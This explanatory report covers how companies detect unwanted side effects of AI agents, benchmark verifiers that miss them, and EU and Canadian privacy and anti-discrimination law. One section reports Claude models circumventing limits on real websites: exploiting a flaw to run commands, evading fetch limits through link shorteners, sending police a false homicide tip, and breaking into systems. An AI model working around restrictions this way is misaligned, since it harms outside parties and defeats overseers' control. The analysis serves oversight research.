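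### Comparing the system before and after

A company can also record the state of a system before and after a task and look for changes nobody asked for. It must check that the agent made the requested change and that the agent changed nothing else. Computer scientists call the second requirement the frame condition.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two widely used benchmarks check for side effects. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as Venmo, and WorkArena gives agents office tasks in a web browser. In both, a program decides whether the agent succeeded. Abrich took correct solutions, introduced a mistake by hand, confirmed the result with a separate check, and then had the benchmark's program grade the run.

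| Mistake introduced | Confirmed errors that passed in AppWorld | Confirmed errors that passed in WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect work | 0 of 168 runs | 0 of 93 runs |
| A change nobody requested | 6 of 48 runs | 36 of 36 runs |

The AppWorld figure understates the problem. The unrequested change was a repeat of the agent's last action, and in 33 of the 48 runs the separate check detected no additional effect from the repeat. Of the other 15 runs, AppWorld caught 9 and passed 6.

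In one task it missed, the agent must ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The correct solution sends three payment requests. The altered run sent one request twice and still passed because the program never counted them. Three published training methods use this task and would give both runs the same reward, so they would not teach an agent to avoid the duplicate.

In WorkArena, the altered runs filled in an extra field on a form. The benchmark uses a script in the web page to detect such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and erases the script's record. When Abrich had the program check after every field, it caught many of the extra entries but still passed all 8 runs in which the last field filled in was a text field or a link to another record.

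Abrich chose the mistakes after reading the benchmarks' code, so the results show that the loopholes exist but not how often agents encounter them. The dinner problem isn't purely hypothetical, though, because 29 failed attempts in AppWorld's own test runs made the same payment request twice.

Counting the new records fixed both AppWorld tasks, and the corrected programs still accepted every correct solution. But when Abrich applied them to 13 earlier agent runs that had passed, they also accepted one in which the agent started playing music without being asked. Each added check catches only the kind of change its author had in mind. A stricter program would list every permitted change and reject all others.

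Counting payment requests requires no personal information about the coworkers, so the count can't show whether someone who received two requests paid twice.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

Sometimes people can make a side effect harmless without changing the agent. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's model of the room doesn't include the damage to the rug, so it has no reason to go around. Their method, environment shaping, works in four steps:

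1. The agent plans its task and shows a person some examples of what it will do.
2. The person estimates the harm from side effects.
3. If the harm is above a level the person will tolerate, the person chooses a change to the surroundings, such as moving the rug.
4. The agent plans again, and the person keeps the change only if the agent can still do its job well enough and the harm has fallen.

The person chooses the change with the highest value of

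reduction in harm − cost of the change

Suppose a family expects the assistant's advice to cause $25 of harm a year through missed rent. Putting the rent money in a separate account on payday would reduce that harm to $5 but take $10 worth of the family's time. The net benefit is $20 − $10 = $10, and the assistant doesn't need to know why the money is unavailable.

The person still has to know about the harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also assume that side effects are undesirable but not dangerous, because their method puts the agent's task first. And the person who can change the surroundings may not be the one who suffers. For example, a landlord can't move a tenant's money into a separate account.

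### The false tip and the limits that failed

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described how its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetched web pages. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

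One of the forms contained the false tip to the Philadelphia police described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

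This is the philosophers' objection in practice. The people who wrote the instructions had thought about purchases and passwords, but not about a form that invites witnesses to a murder to come forward. Under Kovalenko and Redchych's definition, the tip was destructive because it went to other people and the model couldn't take it back. But a label on a general web browsing tool might not have helped, since a click can open a menu or send a statement to the police.

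In other cases, the limits did apply. Fortune reports that in one, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. More detailed instructions might have prevented the false tip, but they are weak protection against an agent that looks for ways around them.

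Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without access, a model can't send a false tip to the police, and nobody has to foresee which websites have sensitive forms. But the limit works only if it is enforced correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which evaluators told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In each case, the model broke into a real organisation's systems.

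### What the agent's own log can reveal

Anthropic's records were enough to show that the tip was false. Bot Mutiny quotes the model's statement that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but Anthropic noted that the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Anyone could have seen this mismatch by comparing the form with the page, without knowing anything about the victim, the family or the detectives.

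Even so, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. The model submitted it on 18 July, and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police nine days later. The delay therefore came mostly from failing to find the right record, not from lacking information about the people affected.

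Finding it can be difficult because there are so many records. When Anthropic investigated the earlier break-ins, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

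A short record of each action would make this easier. If the company stored the time, the tool, the tool's label and the address contacted, it could list every form sent to an outside website and review those first. A budgeting company could keep a similar list without storing conversations or bank balances. The list would still need protection, because a payment to a clinic or an email to a debt adviser can reveal a lot about a family.

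Anthropic's log could not show what happened after the police received the tip. It would have looked the same whether detectives had questioned a victim's neighbours because of the tip or nobody had read it. The police found the submission in their own records and confirmed that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Only the police could establish this, and they could do so only after Anthropic told them about the tip. A complaint channel would not have helped, because until then they didn't know there was anything to complain about.

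If detectives had acted on the tip, only the victim's relatives could have described how it felt to hear of a new witness and then learn that a machine had made the witness up.

### Harms that no single action causes

Limits work best when one recognisable action causes the harm. An agent without permission to delete files can't destroy a family's records. It can't send a message without approval if every message requires it, or make a purchase without access to payments. Restrictions like these can prevent many serious harms with little or no information about the people involved. Someone may still approve the wrong message or overlook a duplicate payment.

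Advice is much harder to restrict. A reply to the user usually isn't a tool action, so it has no label, and comparing the system before and after the conversation will reveal nothing wrong. An assistant that could only talk to users could still cause all 500 additional missed rent payments in the trial.

Slow effects are harder still. Suppose the assistant sends a family an accurate summary of its finances every morning, and after a year the family has stopped checking its own account. No single summary did any harm, but the family may no longer notice when something goes wrong. The assistant might also regularly advise a parent to turn down overtime because childcare would take most of the extra pay. The advice may be right each time and still cause the parent to miss a promotion two years later. A series of replies that each seem harmless may also gradually convince a user of something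 false.

A company that knew which advice caused these harms could restrict it, as with large card payments at the end of the month. To find out, it would have to compare people who received the advice with similar people who didn't, and follow both groups long enough to see their habits or incomes change.

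## What does the law require to be observed, and what does it forbid?

A company has to keep records about people for years to find out whether advice slowly harms them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted such records since 2018. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to monitor the AI systems they sell. A company has to obey both laws, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place apart from a few specific permissions.

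### What the GDPR restricts

Under purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, it may hold only the data it needs for those purposes. It also may not keep the data in identifiable form longer than it needs them.

A company can still look for harm under these rules. If the budgeting company tells families that it will compare missed rent payments between versions, it can make a good case for recording those payments. It would struggle to justify collecting the families' messages as well, since the comparison doesn't use them.

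The GDPR also treats later use for statistics or scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the company protects people's rights and uses anonymous data whenever that is enough. But the company can't use those statistics to make decisions about a particular person. The exception might cover an estimate of the 500 additional missed payments, but not a search for the 200 families who received a false rent confirmation. The company would need another justification for that search, such as its contract with the families.

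### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, policing and credit scoring. The budgeting assistant would be high-risk if the company also used it to assess families' creditworthiness, but not merely because it gives advice about money. The table shows what the law would require or allow in that case, and the legal position in December 2026.

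| Rule | Who it applies to | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | How the system performs throughout its lifetime | Formally applies, but without practical effect |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of incidents such as deaths, and the system's likely part in them | Formally applies, but without practical effect |
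| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, such as lenders | Which groups the system may affect, and how it could harm them | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4a, sensitive data | Providers and users of any AI system, under strict conditions | Permission to use data such as race or health to detect bias | Available since summer 2026 |

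The current monitoring duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight. They may get the data from the businesses that use the system or from other sources. The duty is to observe the system more than the people it affects. It does not require a randomised comparison, so a provider could have extensive performance data and still not know whether its system makes people miss rent payments.

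Article 73 does require providers to consider causes. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood is a sensible standard, because a provider can seldom prove what would have happened to one person without its system.

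The 500 additional missed payments would probably not qualify as a serious incident. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A trial can reveal harm that nobody could identify in any single case, so a reporting system built around single cases is likely to miss it.

Under Article 27, before first using the system, a lender would have to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, and what the lender will do if that harm occurs. The lender can do much of this without data on any individual. But the assessment is a forecast, so the lender would still need evidence from the system's actual use to find out whether the forecast was right.

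### What the digital omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

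Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore lists them as applying from 2 August 2026. But the omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces a presentation on the draft law in which the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on them have no practical effect until then. The Commission was answering a question about Article 86, but the same reasoning covers Articles 72 and 73.

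The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the budgeting company began scoring families in November 2027 and never changed the design, it might never need a monitoring plan for that system.

The omnibus also lightened the remaining duties. The Commission lost its power to impose a standard monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. In its fundamental rights assessment, a lender can reuse parts of the data protection assessment it has already done under the GDPR, but an assessment of how a lender handles data may include little about whom its decisions harm.

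### Permission to record race or health

The conflict between observing harm and protecting privacy is oldest in discrimination law. Since 1990, US mortgage lenders have had to report applicants' race and sex so that regulators can look for unequal treatment. For most other loans, such as car loans, US rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race because lenders could use the answer to discriminate. A car lender that treats Black applicants worse may therefore have no record that shows it.

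The GDPR similarly gives special protection to data on race, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. A company may use them only under one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the AI Act added another for providers of high-risk systems, who could use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader version in a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The conditions are much the same as before:

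1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised staff have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
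6. The company records why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The Commission had wanted to relax the sixth condition from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the final text kept the stricter wording.

The fourth and fifth conditions protect people but make bias harder to measure. If the company can't let anyone else see the data, an independent auditor may have to rely on the company's own calculations. If the company deletes the data after fixing a bias, it has to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned in a later version.

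Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. The maker of an ordinary budgeting assistant could lawfully decline to check whether it harms one ethnic group more than others. The EU made the permission available more than a year before the high-risk rules will require anyone to use it.

### Meta's guesses about race

Companies that don't record race can estimate it, as Meta does to check who sees housing advertisements. The US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminatory advertising and settled the case in June 2022. Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, withdrew one of its targeting tools for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*). The system addresses differences between the audience an advertiser chooses and the people to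 whom Meta's algorithms deliver the ad (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's, formerly Facebook, target advertising system*, 2023).

Its method for guessing race is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

probability of group g = P(g | surname) × P(area | g) / Σ P(h | surname) × P(area | h)

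The sum runs over every group h. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postal area. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

The whole system works roughly as follows:

1. Meta samples the people who are eligible to see an ad and estimates what share of them belongs to each group.
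2. Once it has shown the ad often enough, it makes the same estimate for the people who saw it.
3. It adds differentially private noise to the totals and compares the two sets of shares.
4. If the shares differ too much, it changes how strongly the ad competes for certain viewers, then measures again.

For example, if 20% of the eligible audience is Black but 12% of the ad's views go to Black users, the difference is 8 percentage points. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system for US housing ads in January 2023. For most such ads, the settlement required that by the end of 2023 the difference be at most 10% in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81.0% for estimated race. In December 2023, Meta reported that an outside reviewer had confirmed its compliance. The Justice Department said the court would oversee the settlement until 27 June 2026.

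The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data. Such a test can show that Meta applies the agreed method correctly, but not that its guesses about real users are right. Meta assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, so in the example above it would label everyone with that surname in that area as Black and mislabel a quarter of them.

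Mortgage records include applicants' actual race, so they allow a direct test of BISG. *Fair Lending* (Charles River Associates, 2014) found that at an 80% threshold, the method correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers. A lenders' association commissioned the study, but the result is unsurprising, since many Black Americans have common surnames and live in mixed areas. A lower threshold like Meta's correctly identifies more Black people but also mislabels more white people as Black.

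Earlier, random mistakes about gender made a gap look smaller than it was. Mistakes about race that depend on where people live can also make a gap look larger. Suppose the budgeting assistant has 10,000 users in Eastside, 60% of them Black, and 10,000 in Westside, 10% of them Black. Everyone else is white, and surnames provide no extra information. With a 50% threshold, the company labels everyone in Eastside as Black and everyone in Westside as white.

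| What determines the rate of missed rent | Black households | White households | True gap | Gap the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the area: 2% in Eastside, 1% in Westside | 1.86% | 1.31% | 0.55 points | 1.00 point |
| Only race: 2% for Black households, 1% for white ones | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 point | 0.50 points |

The company can't tell from its own figures which case it is in. Using the probabilities instead of a threshold would give exactly the right gap in the first case, but would shrink the measured gap in the second to about 0.27 points.

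Better guesses would not answer every objection to Meta's system. Imana and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement counts views of an ad instead of the people who see it, so ten views by one Black user would count the same as one view each by ten white users. The settlement also allows Meta to narrow a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group. When they tested the system with real ads, it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an ad for the same budget.

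### Airbnb's photographs and LinkedIn's survey

Airbnb needed a different measure, because its hosts can discriminate only based on what they see. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) had sent requests from invented guests to about 6,400 Airbnb listings. Hosts accepted 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from guests with distinctively Black names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, they measured discrimination without learning any real guest's race. But invented requests waste hosts' time, and a company can't send them continuously to every host.

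Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020, studies real bookings instead. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Airbnb sends guests' photographs and first names to an outside contractor, whose staff record what race they think each person is. Before analysts see those labels alongside booking results, Airbnb removes account details and coarsens the data so that several people share each combination of values. The people who share a combination must not all have the same perceived race, because then anyone who recognised a guest's combination would learn that guest's perceived race.

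Airbnb later reported that in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their booking attempts, and guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of theirs. These figures leave out anyone who expected a refusal and never tried to book. Coarser data make small differences harder to detect. Guests were included in the project unless they opted out, so strangers classified many people who had never agreed to it.

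LinkedIn starts with the same kind of guess as Meta and corrects it with a survey. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Osoba and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines BISG with the self-reported race of a small share of members, which shows how often the guesses are wrong. The system then compares the estimates with the results of LinkedIn's algorithms while both are encrypted, and adds noise to the totals it releases. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, self-reported race could reveal whether Black and white families in the same area had different rates of missed rent. But the correction works only if members who answer the survey resemble those who don't.

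These methods would be harder to use in Europe. Several countries, including France, have no census figures on race to base the guesses on. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. Inferred race probably has the same protection as recorded race, so a company that guesses it would still need to rely on Article 4a or another exception.

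### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Meta's case also shows how far a legal measure can be from the harm behind it. The harm is that a family never hears about a home, but the settlement's measure is the composition of an ad's views. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that this is a general danger. From the history of impact assessments in other fields, such as environmental protection, they concluded that people decide which effects to count, how to measure them and who must respond, rather than simply discovering impacts. The result stands in for harms that others experience. When a company makes those choices alone, it tends to pick numbers its own departments can understand and manage.

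The budgeting company would naturally measure missed rent, because banks record it. A family that pays on time by skipping meals, or because a grandmother covers the shortfall, would then count as a success. Collecting more bank records would make the measure more precise, but it would still miss these harms.

Metcalf and colleagues propose letting affected people and outside experts help decide what to measure, and choosing measures as close as possible to actual harm. The company could, without surveillance, ask a few dozen tenants and landlords what goes wrong when money runs short. If they mentioned skipped meals, it could add a question about that to a voluntary survey. Their answers could also show that some of the data the company collects are useless.

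European law only weakly encourages consulting affected people. The GDPR tells companies to seek the views of the people whose data they process "where appropriate", but those people need not include a landlord. An explanatory passage in the AI Act suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups in a fundamental rights assessment, but Article 27 does not require it. Consultation can also be a formality if the company chooses whom to ask and can ignore the answers. Metcalf and colleagues therefore put as much weight on who has the authority to demand changes as on who takes part.

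### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into ChatGPT. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers the training and release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. The regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose but found that it had taken far too much personal information from public websites, including details of people's health and political views and information about children.

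The regulators were less critical of OpenAI's use of ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, which they considered proportionate after a filter had removed some identifying details. But the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained users' express consent, because the conversations could still contain sensitive information and many users did not realise that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI should have kept conversations out of training by default.

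The same investigation faulted OpenAI for checking too little. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not assessed how accurate their statements about people were. It could run that test on consenting volunteers, so this demand need not conflict with the one to collect less. Requests to remove information are harder to reconcile with collecting less. To stop ChatGPT from repeating something about a person, OpenAI first had to verify that the information was about them and then add it to a blocklist, so it had to hold personal details to suppress them.

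OpenAI had also released the models without a final policy on how long to keep personal information. It had no schedule for deleting data from public websites and kept the data for as long as it needed them to train further models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that OpenAI has since adopted formal retention schedules and retired the older models. OpenAI also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may review their conversations and use them for training. The federal regulator considers the complaint conditionally resolved, but the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because the models still rely on data collected without the consent their laws require.

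These findings are about training and don't address keeping conversations for safety, but they suggest how a regulator might approach the question. Even with a good purpose, OpenAI still had to collect only what it needed, tell people clearly and set a time limit. A company that keeps conversations to detect violence or misuse would be in a stronger position if it stated that purpose separately, limited who could read them and fixed a date for deleting them. A policy of keeping them "as long as necessary for safety" would invite the same criticism as OpenAI's open-ended storage of training data.

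By then OpenAI was also under pressure from the other direction. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it agreed to work more closely with Canadian police and health agencies, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. Canada's federal privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company can disclose only what it still has. The shooting came eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's first account, so a rule that deleted every conversation after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence months before the shooting. A company could delete ordinary conversations quickly and set a longer fixed period for the few that its reviewers found alarming. But it would then keep the most sensitive records the longest, including those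 of many people who were never dangerous.
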